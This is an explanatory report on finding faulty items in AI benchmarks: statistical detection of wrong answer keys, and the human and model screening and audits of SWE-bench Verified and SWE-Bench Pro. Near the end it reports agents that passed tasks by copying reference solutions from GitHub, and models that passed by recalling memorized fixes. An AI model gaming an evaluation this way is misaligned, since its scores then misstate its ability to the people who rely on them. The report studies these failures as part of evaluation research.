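The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. On a sound four-option item with a = 2, b = 0, c = 0.25 and d = 1, a weak model's answer (θ = −1) matches the key 34 percent of the time, and a strong model's answer (θ = 1) matches it 91 percent of the time.

If the ceiling is 0 instead, the formula becomes c × (1 − σ(a(θ − b))), and the probability *falls* from c toward 0 as ability rises. For each item, Land and Bikel find the best-fitting curve with a ceiling of 1 and the best-fitting curve with a ceiling of 0, then compare them. They measure fit by the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to each model's actual result, averaged over the models. A value closer to 0 means a better fit. The item's score is

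Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

and a positive score means that the falling curve fits better.

Suppose 10 weak models with θ = −1 and 10 strong models with θ = 1 answer an item. Six of the weak models agree with the key, but only one of the strong models does.

- With a ceiling of 1, the curve can rise or stay flat but cannot fall. The best it can do is a flat line at 7/20, or 0.35, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.647.
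- With a ceiling of 0, the curve can pass through 0.6 for the weak models and 0.1 for the strong ones (for example, with a = 1.3, b = −0.69 and c = 1). The average log-likelihood is −0.499.

The score is −0.499 − (−0.647) = 0.148, so the method flags the item.

### What the method found

Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Three of these, GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems), ask factual questions. The other four show two or more responses to a prompt and ask which is better. They first estimated the models' abilities from items on which generally stronger models did better, so that bad items would not distort the scale. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted curves for each item separately.

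The method flagged 874 items. Among the 200 with the highest scores, 95 percent had wrong keys, not counting items labeled "subjective", which have more than one acceptable answer. Of all 874 flagged items, 81 percent were wrongly keyed or subjective, compared with 3 percent of unflagged items.

These percentages depend on labels from GPT-5.4, because 20,000 items were too many to review by hand. The model judged each key after reading other models' arguments for and against it. Since GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, Land and Bikel repeated the analysis without its answers and got nearly the same ranking. That check doesn't rule out mistakes that strong models share, which would affect both the scores and the labels. When the researchers read the highest-scoring items, they found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a key when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

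The statistical model also adds less than one might expect from its complexity. Simply ranking items by how often the ten strongest models' answers differ from the key reached 91.5 percent precision on the top 200 items.

Some of the wrong keys had passed from one benchmark to another. In one calculus problem, a hawk drops its prey, and the solver must find the length of the prey's path. The original textbook answer is 209.1 meters. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, turned the problem into a ten-option question and marked 198.7 meters as correct, although 209.1 was among the options. JudgeBench, one of the seven benchmarks, then reused the wrong key.

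### Why ambiguous items are harder to detect

A wrongly keyed item usually has one correct answer, and stronger models are more likely to find it. They therefore agree with the key less often, which is the pattern the score measures. An ambiguous item produces this pattern only if stronger models prefer a reading that the key doesn't accept.

In the example with 20 models, suppose the item has two equally reasonable readings, and half of the models at each level choose the keyed reading. A flat line at 0.5 then fits best under both ceilings. The score is 0, and the method does not flag the item, although half of the strongest models lose the point. If instead three of the weak models and five of the strong ones agree with the key, a rising curve fits best and the item looks sound.

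The method does catch some ambiguous items. One GSM8K problem asks what James pays to hire a horse-drawn carriage for four hours. The first hour is free, the next costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The price might double every hour, for a total of $15 + $30 + $60 = $105, or each later hour might cost twice the first paid hour, for $15 + $30 + $30 = $75. The answer key gives $75, but about 80 percent of models answered $105, including all the strongest reasoning models.

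Land and Bikel found that items without a single best answer cluster toward the lower end of the flagged list, which explains much of the drop in precision from 95 to 81 percent. The method might also miss many such items. On GSM8K, it flagged only 5 of about 1,300 problems, while the platinum researchers deleted 26 of 300 as badly written. The comparison is rough, partly because the multiple-choice version can remove an ambiguity. If James's options had included $75 but not $105, a solver would have known which reading to use.

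A sound item can also get a positive score if one of its wrong options attracts strong models, since weak models sometimes guess the keyed answer. Land and Bikel think this explains the six GPQA Diamond questions that the method flagged, but they assumed that all GPQA keys were correct, so some of the six could contain real errors.

### Faults that each method misses

Take the earlier question "How many natural numbers are smaller than 5?" with a key of 5, which counts 0 as a natural number. The question is ambiguous however models answer it, but whether a method that relies on their answers notices depends on what they say:

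| How the models answer | Platinum method: inspect any item that a model misses | Item response method |
|---|---|---|
| All answer 5 | Not inspected | Dropped before the analysis |
| Weak and strong models split evenly between 4 and 5 | Inspected | Not flagged |
| Weak models split, but strong models answer 4 | Inspected | Flagged |
| All answer 4 | Inspected | Dropped before the analysis |

The item response method drops unanimous items because they do not help separate strong models from weak ones, but some of these items have the worst keys in a benchmark. Land and Bikel read the 27 items on which every model except the specialized scoring models disagreed with the key, and judged 22 of them wrongly keyed and the other 5 subjective. Anyone who uses the method should therefore also list the items that no model gets right.

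Someone who reads the question can notice the ambiguity in all four cases, but only if they think of the second interpretation. A person who learned that the natural numbers start at 0 may see nothing wrong. Reading the question is also the only one of these approaches that can distinguish a wrong key from an ambiguous question.

Methods that rely on disagreement can miss wrong keys when models have seen a benchmark's answers during training, because a model that has memorized a wrong key will agree with it. Gema and colleagues suspected this in MMLU's law and logic questions, where some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Land and Bikel found that one model, built to score other models' responses, agreed with 78 percent of the keys their method had flagged as likely errors, while similar models agreed with 38 percent. The cause could be memorization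 or training aimed too closely at the benchmark, and its answers alone are not enough to determine which.

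## SWE-bench Verified: removing underspecified coding tasks

The simplest remedy for a faulty item is to delete it. In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team took this approach and released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that programmers had screened by hand. OpenAI had found in testing that some tasks looked hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. Such tasks make models seem less capable than they are.

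### How developers labeled the tasks

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience and drew 1,699 tasks at random from SWE-bench's 2,294. The screening went as follows:

1. OpenAI's engineers carefully labeled 50 tasks themselves and used them to test applicants.
2. Each applicant had to pass that test and received detailed feedback. Applicants did not have to know the projects in advance, but they had time to study each codebase.
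3. Three developers worked on each task separately. They rated how well the issue text specified the task, ignoring external links and the discussion below the issue.
4. They compared the tests with the gold patch and the issue, and rated whether the fail-to-pass tests would accept every reasonable solution.
5. They estimated how long the fix would take and noted any other major problem, such as tests that a solver could easily trick.
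6. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels on each scale. It removed every task with a 2 or 3 on either scale, and every task with another major problem.
7. From what remained, OpenAI took as many tasks of more than an hour as it could and filled the other places at random, up to 500.

Both scales run from 0 to 3. OpenAI's instructions to the developers define the levels as follows, with the original wording in quotation marks:

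| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "it is clear what is required for a successful solution" | "The tests perfectly cover all possible solutions" |
| 1 | Some blanks to fill in, but "there is a sensible interpretation of what is required" | Most correct solutions pass, but "some unusual solutions may be missed" |
| 2 | "vague and there is room for ambiguity" | "some perfectly reasonable solutions may be missed" |
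| 3 | "almost impossible to understand what you are being asked to do" | Too narrow or broad, or "they look for something different than what the issue is about" |

The line between 1 and 2 determines whether a task is removed, and developers can easily draw it in different places. In the date example, a developer who finds 25/12/2020 elsewhere in the code might give the issue a 1, because the existing code shows which format the project uses. A developer who overlooks it would probably give the issue a 2, and would also give the tests a 2 because they reject March 4. One ambiguity can therefore produce severe labels on both scales.

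The question about tests covers whether they reject valid solutions. Developers could report low-coverage tests, which let bad solutions pass, mainly under "other major problems", so the screening was much better suited to finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient.

### From a clear task to a nearly impossible one

OpenAI's example of a good task comes from SymPy. The issue gives one expression that crashes the function `kernS`, and the test checks that `kernS` now returns the right value for that expression. A developer gave it a 0 on both scales.

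At the other end is scikit-learn-14520, the task about the `copy` setting that has no effect. The setting belongs to `TfidfVectorizer`, a tool that turns documents into tables of word weights. The test trains the tool on a few sample documents and then uses it with `copy=True`. To pass, a solver has to make three choices that the issue leaves open:

- retire the setting instead of making it work;
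- announce this with a `DeprecationWarning`, Python's standard warning for features on their way out;
- word the warning exactly as the project did, beginning "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and ending with a sentence that promises removal in version 0.24.

A warning that reads "The copy setting does nothing and will disappear in version 0.24" would fail, although it gives users the same information. In the instructions, the issue has a rating of 2 and the tests have a rating of 3.

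Even if the user had written "please retire the `copy` setting", the test would still have rejected any warning worded differently from the one in the test. In a reanalysis of OpenAI's labels, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a very similar task from SWE-bench. The issue clearly asks the developers of Django, a web framework, to retire a feature called `length_is` in favor of `length`. The developers who labeled the task faulted its test because it checks for an exact message that the issue doesn't give.

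### What the filter removed

At least one of the three developers rated the issue text 2 or 3 in 38.3 percent of tasks, and the tests 2 or 3 in 61.1 percent. OpenAI removed 68.3 percent of the sample for these or other major problems. That left about 539 tasks, from which it chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

The two flag rates add up to 99.4 percent, so at least 31.1 percent of all tasks had both flags, and at most 7.2 percent had a flagged issue but unflagged tests. If OpenAI had ignored the issue ratings and filtered on the tests alone, it would have removed nearly the same tasks. One would expect this if vagueness matters mainly when the grader rejects some reasonable responses.

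The filter removed about 88 percent of the tasks that developers estimated would take more than an hour, compared with about 63 percent of the shorter ones. The longer tasks made up 22.2 percent of the sample, or about 377 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has only 45 of them, even though OpenAI kept as many as it could.

A likely reason is that a larger change involves more decisions, and the tests may depend on any of them. In the reanalysis, the gold patch averaged 78 lines when all three developers faulted the tests and 14 lines when all three accepted them.

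### The highest-label rule

OpenAI removed a task if even one developer gave it a severe label. It explained that faults are easy to miss, and it accepted that the rule would also remove sound tasks.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 tasks are sound and 500 are faulty. Each of three developers wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound tasks and misses 40 percent of the faulty ones, and their mistakes are independent. A task survives only if all three pass it. The probability of that is 0.9³, or 0.729, for a sound task and 0.4³, or 0.064, for a faulty one, so the rule removes about 27 percent of the sound tasks and keeps about 6 percent of the faulty ones.

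| Rule for removing a task | Sound tasks kept | Faulty tasks kept | Faulty share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only developer flags it | 450 | 200 | 31% |
| At least two of three flag it | 486 | 176 | 27% |
| At least one of three flags it | 365 | 32 | 8% |

With these error rates, a majority vote is hardly better than one developer at keeping faulty tasks out, because two developers will often miss the same fault by chance. The highest-label rule discards more sound tasks, but OpenAI had plenty of tasks and needed only a few hundred. The rule is a good choice for someone who wants a clean set and can accept a smaller one.

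But the developers' mistakes were probably not independent, because they all followed the same rubric, trained on the same examples and judged projects that many of them did not know well. If they all missed the same 40 percent of faulty tasks, 40 percent would survive instead of 6. If they all raised the same false alarms, the filter would discard 10 percent of sound tasks instead of 27. For any given error rates, the real filter therefore probably discarded fewer sound tasks than the example suggests and kept more faulty ones.

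There is some evidence that all three developers sometimes missed the same fault. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reread the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three had accepted and rejected 148, mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the issue never gave. OpenAI's instructions explicitly warn about error messages, so the developers had been told about this fault. They may have considered exact messages normal, since many projects test for them. Individual cases are debatable, but three developers who are all lenient about error messages will catch few more of these faults than one would.

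Estimates of how many of the 500 tasks are still faulty vary widely. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, put the share at 5 to 10 percent. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two AI models as judges and flagged 23 percent for overly strict tests.

### How much the developers agreed

OpenAI published every developer's labels, so other researchers could check how often the three developers on each task agreed. Counts in the reanalysis imply that they rarely agreed about vague issues. About 650 tasks had at least one severe label for the issue text, but only 61 had three. For the tests, about 1,040 tasks had at least one severe label and 321 had three.

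The labels are still far from random. If each developer had flagged issues by rolling dice, at the rate needed to reach 38.3 percent overall, all three would have agreed on only about 6 tasks. But the headline figures depend heavily on the rule for combining labels:

| Fault | At least one developer flags it | All three flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified issue | 38.3% | 3.6% |
| Tests that reject valid solutions | 61.1% | 18.9% |

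The 38.3 percent is therefore best read as the share of issues that at least one of three careful developers found too vague, and it is a poor estimate of the share that most developers would find too vague.

*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement among the developers' labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa but works with any number of labelers. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.67 before they rely on a set of labels. Alpha was 0.41 for the labels on the tests. For those on the issue text, the paper gives 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another.

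The same team tried the rubric on 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection. Seven software engineering researchers labeled the tasks, with two assigned to each. They practiced for a week on OpenAI's published labels, met regularly to discuss disagreements, and spent about 882 hours in all. Their weekly agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the issue text and from slightly below zero to 0.39 for the tests, never reaching 0.67.

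Oliva and colleagues conclude that clarity is inherently subjective, but their results could also mean that the labelers didn't know the projects well enough. The labelers agreed most about the tests in a week with many tasks from a project they had already discussed in depth, and least when they turned to an unfamiliar one. People who know a project's conventions can fill in missing details that an outsider can't, so two outsiders who have learned different amounts about the project will draw the line between 1 and 2 differently.

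Labelers can also resolve disagreements by discussing them. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in seven other programming languages, followed OpenAI's guidelines but had two people label each task, compare their answers and agree on one label. It kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, or 66 percent, while OpenAI's filter kept 32 percent. The tasks came from different projects, so the labeling procedure alone can't explain the gap. In a discussion, a developer who has spotted a real fault may give in to a confident colleague, whereas under OpenAI's rule that developer's label would have removed the task.

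### Reproducing the labels with models

Oliva and colleagues estimate that human screening costs about $100,000 per 1,000 tasks, and they built SPICE to do the same job for about $5. To rate an issue, SPICE gives a language model its text and a checklist based on the reasons OpenAI's developers wrote for their labels. To rate the tests, it adds the files that the gold patch and the tests change, along with a summary of the codebase. It runs each step three times and takes the majority verdict.

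On 110 tasks, the best model for each question matched the majority of OpenAI's developers 87.3 percent of the time on issue clarity and 68.5 percent of the time on the tests. Team members who checked a smaller set of SPICE's verdicts by hand accepted 93.5 percent of those on issues but only 60 percent of those on tests. SPICE often rated simple, valid tests as inadequate.

Accuracy is a weak measure here because most issues are clear. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* retested SPICE with newer models on 300 tasks where the three developers had agreed about the issue. Eighteen of the issues were underspecified, so a program that called every issue clear would have been right 94 percent of the time while missing all 18. Running on the model Qwen3.8-27B, SPICE found 14 of the 18 but also flagged 21 of the 282 clear issues. The researchers' own tool, which applies lessons from earlier labels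 to new tasks, found 11 with 5 false alarms.

Other attempts had the same difficulty. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) trained a model on OpenAI's labels, and it judged issue clarity with 79 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for calling every issue clear. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) tested several models and prompts against the highest of the three labels. Accuracy ranged from 57 to 69 percent, compared with 62 percent for calling every issue clear, and the models found only 5 to 40 percent of the flagged issues.

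These results partly reflect how the labels were made. Each label is the highest of three developers' ratings, so it often comes from one developer whom the other two contradicted, and no model could reliably predict which developer would object.

Models do much better on tasks where the developers were unanimous. Aggarwal and Hu collected tasks that OpenAI had excluded because all three developers faulted the tests, although all three found the issue clear. They gave their judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, only the issue and the tests. Both judges flagged 65 of the 67 such tasks held out for the final check. They also flagged 4 of 94 tasks whose tests all three developers had accepted and nearly all leading agents had passed.

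Both groups consist of clear cases, so the judges' accuracy on disputed tasks is unknown. OpenAI's labels have also been public since 2024, so some may have been in the judges' training data. Even so, current models can probably do the easy part of the screening, leaving people to decide how much vagueness to allow in a benchmark.

### Impossible tasks or merely hard ones?

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the tasks, up from 16 percent on the full benchmark. Both runs used Agentless, a program that guides a model through finding and fixing a bug. The best systems had reached 80.9 percent by February 2026, when OpenAI judged the benchmark no longer suitable for measuring its leading models. The reason for GPT-4o's higher score still matters, because removing hard but well-specified tasks would also raise scores.

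If the sample and the final 500 tasks are representative, GPT-4o must have solved roughly 8 percent of the removed tasks. Had they all been impossible, its 16 percent would have come entirely from the 31.7 percent of tasks that survived the filter, and it would have scored about 50 percent on those instead of 33.2 percent. Some of the removed tasks it solved were presumably sound ones that a developer had flagged by mistake. In others, the model may have guessed the expected solution or remembered it from training.

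The removed tasks were therefore much less solvable than the rest, but it is too strong to call them all impossible. GPT-4o may have done badly on them because they were unfair or because they were difficult.

Removing longer tasks explains little of the jump in GPT-4o's score. If GPT-4o could solve no tasks that take more than an hour, its 16 percent score on the full benchmark would mean it solved about 21 percent of the shorter ones. Raising the share of shorter tasks from 78 to 91 percent, as the filter did, would then lift its score to only about 19 percent.

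OpenAI also compared scores within bands of estimated time, such as under 15 minutes or 15 minutes to an hour. If the filter had only changed the mix of short and long tasks, the score within each band would have stayed the same. Scores within bands did stay roughly the same on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset chosen to be easier. On SWE-bench Verified, average scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two shortest, which contain most of the tasks.

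Suppose a band has 100 tasks, 40 of them impossible, and a model solves 18 of the other 60. Its score is 18 percent. Removing the impossible tasks raises the score to 18 out of 60, or 30 percent, although the model has not improved and the remaining tasks are no easier.

But scores would also rise within a band if the filter removed fair tasks that took more effort to understand. The time estimates assume a clarified issue, so the bands measure the work of writing the fix, not the work of figuring out what the user wants. A vague complaint and a precise bug report go into the same band if each needs a two-line change, even though the precise report is easier to solve when both are solvable. The comparison with SWE-bench Lite does not rule this out, because Lite used different criteria and did not screen for clarity in the same way.

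The bands are also rough. Brand and Denain cite a small trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four tasks from the band of under 15 minutes. If tasks within a band vary this much, the clear ones could easily be the quicker ones. Brand and Denain also note that many bug reports include a suggested fix. They regard this as normal, but it is another way a well-written issue can make the programming easier.

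The rise within bands is therefore good evidence that the result isn't simply due to a change in the mix of short and long tasks, but weaker evidence that the removed tasks were impossible.

A stronger test would keep the solutions fixed and change only the grader. Aggarwal and Hu did this with tasks that had survived the 2024 filter. They began with the same kind of comparison as OpenAI, looking at how often the 30 best public submissions solved tasks that the two judges had or had not flagged:

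| Estimated time | Tasks not flagged | Tasks flagged for strict tests |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 93% | 41% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 85% | 32% |
| More than 1 hour | 68% | 16% |

The same objection applies to these gaps, since the judges might have flagged harder tasks. The researchers therefore had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61 percent passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29 percent of the patches passed those. Some of the patches that passed may still be wrong, but the difference suggests that many had failed because of the tests.

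The tasks that OpenAI removed in 2024 probably include many failures of this kind, since developers had flagged most of them because of their tests. The experiment provides less evidence about vague issues, where the solver may have done something quite different from what the user wanted. As a follow-up, Aggarwal and Hu propose the opposite repair. They suggest adding the missing requirements to the task description and measuring how many more tasks the agents solve.

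## What filtering missed, and the attempt to write the requirements in

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, so it audited tasks that had passed its 2024 filter.

The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, compared with three in 2024, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks:

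| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Hidden requirements | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

### What the 59.4 percent refers to

OpenAI showed that 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or about 16 percent, are faulty. It found them among 138 tasks, 27.6 percent of the benchmark, that it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. A task that rejects correct solutions is much more likely to end up in such a group than a sound one, so the share of flawed tasks among the 138 does not apply to the whole benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, for example, wrongly gives it as the share of all the benchmark's tasks that are flawed.

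The true number is probably higher, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks. Some may have low-coverage tests that o3 passed with an incomplete fix, and an audit that starts from failures will miss most of those. Overly strict tests are probably much rarer among the 362. Aggarwal and Hu used AI judges to look for such tests in the whole benchmark. The judges flagged 85 percent of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions had solved, but only 5 percent of the tasks that at least 90 percent of those submissions had solved.

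Outsiders can't check the 82 tasks one by one. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings without the labels for each task, unlike in 2024.

### Two requirements that the issues leave out

OpenAI's example of an overly strict test is pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code and includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. For the line `def __init__(self, a: str = None)`, the user wants the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

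Suppose a solver writes a function called `read_type_hint`, connects it to pyreverse and gets the right diagram. The hidden tests begin by importing a function called `get_annotation`, which the project's developers introduced in their own fix and which doesn't appear in the issue. Python can't find that function, so it stops with an error before running any of the tests in the file, and the solver fails despite getting the right diagram.

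SWE-bench's creators had tried to remove tasks like this one, and all three developers who screened it in 2024 must have rated its tests acceptable.

The hidden requirement in sympy-18199, the SymPy task about a missing root, takes more work to meet. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` is meant to find numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, it misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. In the issue's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, 0 should be among the answers because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. A solver can fix this with a short check for whether p divides a.

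The description of the original pull request, which also fixed two other problems, lists support for composite moduli, meaning values of p that are not prime. These need a more elaborate method. For example, x² = 4 modulo 15 has four solutions, 2, 7, 8 and 13, which a program would normally find by solving the equation modulo 3 and modulo 5 and combining the results. The issue's only example uses 17, a prime, and its text contains no request for anything more general. OpenAI reports that models often made only the fix that the issue describes.

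### How a remembered fix fills the gap

A model can meet a hidden requirement if it already knows the original fix. OpenAI began to suspect this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

This happened in django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that lets a group of web forms change existing database records without adding new ones. The issue does not specify that name, and a solver could reasonably call the parameter `allow_new` instead. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that there was an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django's developers had added it in version 4.1, and the model had learned this from the project's release notes, which were in its training data.

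OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for knowledge of the benchmark. It found that each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks.

If a model was trained on the original fixes, an underspecified task can measure what it memorized instead of how well it programs. Suppose a benchmark has 84 sound tasks and 16 with a requirement nobody could infer, and two models that are equally good at programming each solve 63 of the sound tasks. The first model was not trained on the fixes and fails all 16 underspecified tasks, so it scores 63. The second solves 8 of them because it memorized the missing details, so it scores 71.

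If both models improve until they solve every sound task, they will score 84 and 92. Better programming can't raise either score further, but more exposure to the original fixes can. SWE-bench Verified may have been close to this point by February 2026. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks without outside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best result at the time.

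That limit is only approximate, because a solver can sometimes get a missing detail right anyway. Aggarwal and Hu note that an agent might guess it, infer it from the project's code or recall it from training. They suggest asking models for the details with and without access to the code, and comparing models released at different times. GPT-5.2's reasoning is good evidence of recall in django-14725, but it doesn't show how the model passed the other 30 tasks.

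### Writing the requirements into the task

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its builders had people rewrite vague issues. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the company's page about the benchmark, describes this as a way to keep the original technical challenge while giving solvers enough information.

Rewriting is especially useful for long tasks, which OpenAI's 2024 filter had mostly removed. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. The average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files.

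Each task description has up to three parts:

- The *problem statement* resembles a GitHub issue. Writers draw on the original issue, discussions and code changes, and fill in missing information. One change to an email program came with only the line "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". The rewritten version explains which contact files fail to load, how to reproduce the failure and what should happen instead.
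- The *requirements* add details that the tests check. If a test looks for an exact error message, for example, a requirement should give the message.
- The *interface* lists the functions and classes that the solution must create or change, with their names, locations, inputs and outputs. Writers include it only when a task needs it.

In the paper's main example, the problem statement explains why Open Library, a website that catalogs books, needs to look up missing information in Google Books. One requirement is that the program log a warning and save nothing if a search returns more than one book. The interface requires `scripts/affiliate_server.py` to contain a function called `fetch_google_book`, which takes a book's ISBN and returns the data from Google, or nothing if the request fails.

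The same approach would have fixed both of OpenAI's examples. An interface entry for `get_annotation` would have given solvers the name that the pylint tests import, and a requirement to support composite moduli would have made the extra work in the SymPy task explicit.

Deng and colleagues write that the requirements describe behavior without prescribing how to implement it. Their own example doesn't fully follow this rule. It requires the solver to save the data with `Batch.add_items`, and the interface includes a class that collects up to ten Amazon identifiers and processes them together. These instructions leave a programmer with fewer design decisions to make.

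Deng and colleagues also measured how much the additions matter. GPT-5 solved 25.9 percent of the public tasks with all three parts and 8.4 percent with only the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from 22.7 to 8.2 percent. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the solver doesn't know what the tests require.

That must be part of the explanation, since few solvers would happen to choose the name `fetch_google_book`. But the additions also specify which files to change and how to divide up the work, which would raise scores even if the tests accepted every valid solution. The experiment can't separate the two effects, though engineers could by reading the failed patches that models wrote from the problem statement alone. If most of these were correct, the tests would be the main cause of the drop.

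### What the audits of SWE-Bench Pro found

The forum post that described the reversed "not in the list" operator appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Its author had audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found two common faults. One was that many tests barely checked the requested feature. For example, a task from the forum software NodeBB requires that people be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply one.

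The other complaint was that the added requirements often prescribe details that no test checks. This doesn't cause correct solutions to fail, but a model that ignores these details gets the same mark as one that follows them, so the score is weak evidence of whether a model can follow a detailed specification. The extra text can also reveal part of the design.

In July 2026, OpenAI published a larger audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

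- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could also run the tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, which was that 200 tasks were broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own opinions before they saw any of the AI analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1 percent.

OpenAI summarizes the two results as about 30 percent. It sorts the faults into four types, which do not all affect scores in the same direction:

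| Fault | What happens | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests reject working solutions over details that the prompt leaves open | Lower |
| Hidden requirements | The tests check for something that a solver could not reasonably infer | Lower |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete solutions pass | Higher |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests | Lower |

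The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading prompt, also from Open Library. The description specifies one space, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

According to OpenAI, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the fault types assigned by the agents in 74 percent of cases. In the other 26 percent, the two reviews differed on the type of fault, but not necessarily on whether the task was broken. The engineers often gave a task several labels. Their biggest difference from the agents was over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 percent.

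Both figures for low-coverage tests may be too low. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, but attempts tend to pass low-coverage tests. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag.

Aggarwal and Hu found little sign that the added requirements had solved the problem of strict tests. Their judges read the requirements and interface as part of each task and still flagged 35 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's public set, compared with 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Excluding 75 tasks that another team had already identified as too strict lowers the 35 percent to 31. The comparison isn't entirely fair to SWE-Bench Pro, because its tasks are larger and involve more decisions. The researchers also had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so they couldn't measure how often their judges flagged sound tasks by mistake.

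OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it. This time it did not name a replacement. It called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically for testing models.

### How a model can pass broken tasks

OpenAI's July post reports that about 30 percent of the public tasks are broken, yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3 percent. If 70 percent of the tasks are sound, they can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points must come from broken ones.

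There is no contradiction, because a model can pass a broken task. "Broken" means that the mark may not reflect the quality of the solution. The minimum number of such passes depends on which review one uses. A score of 80.3 percent is 587 passes out of 731:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Minimum passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
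| Broken tasks with low-coverage tests as the main fault | 30 | 69 |
| Minimum passes on other broken tasks | 26 | 36 |

These minimums assume the model passed every remaining task. If it failed some of them, it must have passed more of the broken ones.

Low-coverage tests are the most obvious source of the extra points. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a check by Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark. Datacurve sampled 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and used a language model to grade the patches that agents wrote for them. The benchmark's tests had accepted 8.5 percent of the patches the model graded as wrong and rejected 24 percent of those it graded as correct.

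But low-coverage tests probably don't explain all the extra points. Even if the model passed every task where low-coverage tests were the main fault, it would still need 26 or 36 passes on other broken tasks. Some of those tasks may also have had low-coverage tests, since the engineers often found more than one fault.

Lucky guesses can account for some of the rest. If a test accepts only one of two equally likely choices, a model with no information about the test will pass half the time. Models can do better than chance if the test follows a common convention. On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best submissions solved an average of 31 percent of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as having strict tests, although some of those passes probably came from memorization.

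A model that has memorized the original solution can pass almost any broken task, because its patch will have the names, messages and spacing that the tests require. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have mentioned signs of memorization in footnotes to their SWE-Bench Pro scores. OpenAI's February audit had found less memorization on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model it tested could reproduce a complete gold patch.

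Some agents also looked up the answers. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that a leading model passed 351 tasks by copying reference solutions word for word from GitHub. When the researchers blocked access to GitHub, the model still passed only 237 of them. The other 114 would be worth almost 16 points, more than enough to account for the 10 points, but some may have been sound tasks that were too hard for the model.

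The sources of the extra points can't be separated without labels for each task, which OpenAI did not publish for this audit either. With those labels, researchers could see which faults were present in the 587 tasks the model passed.

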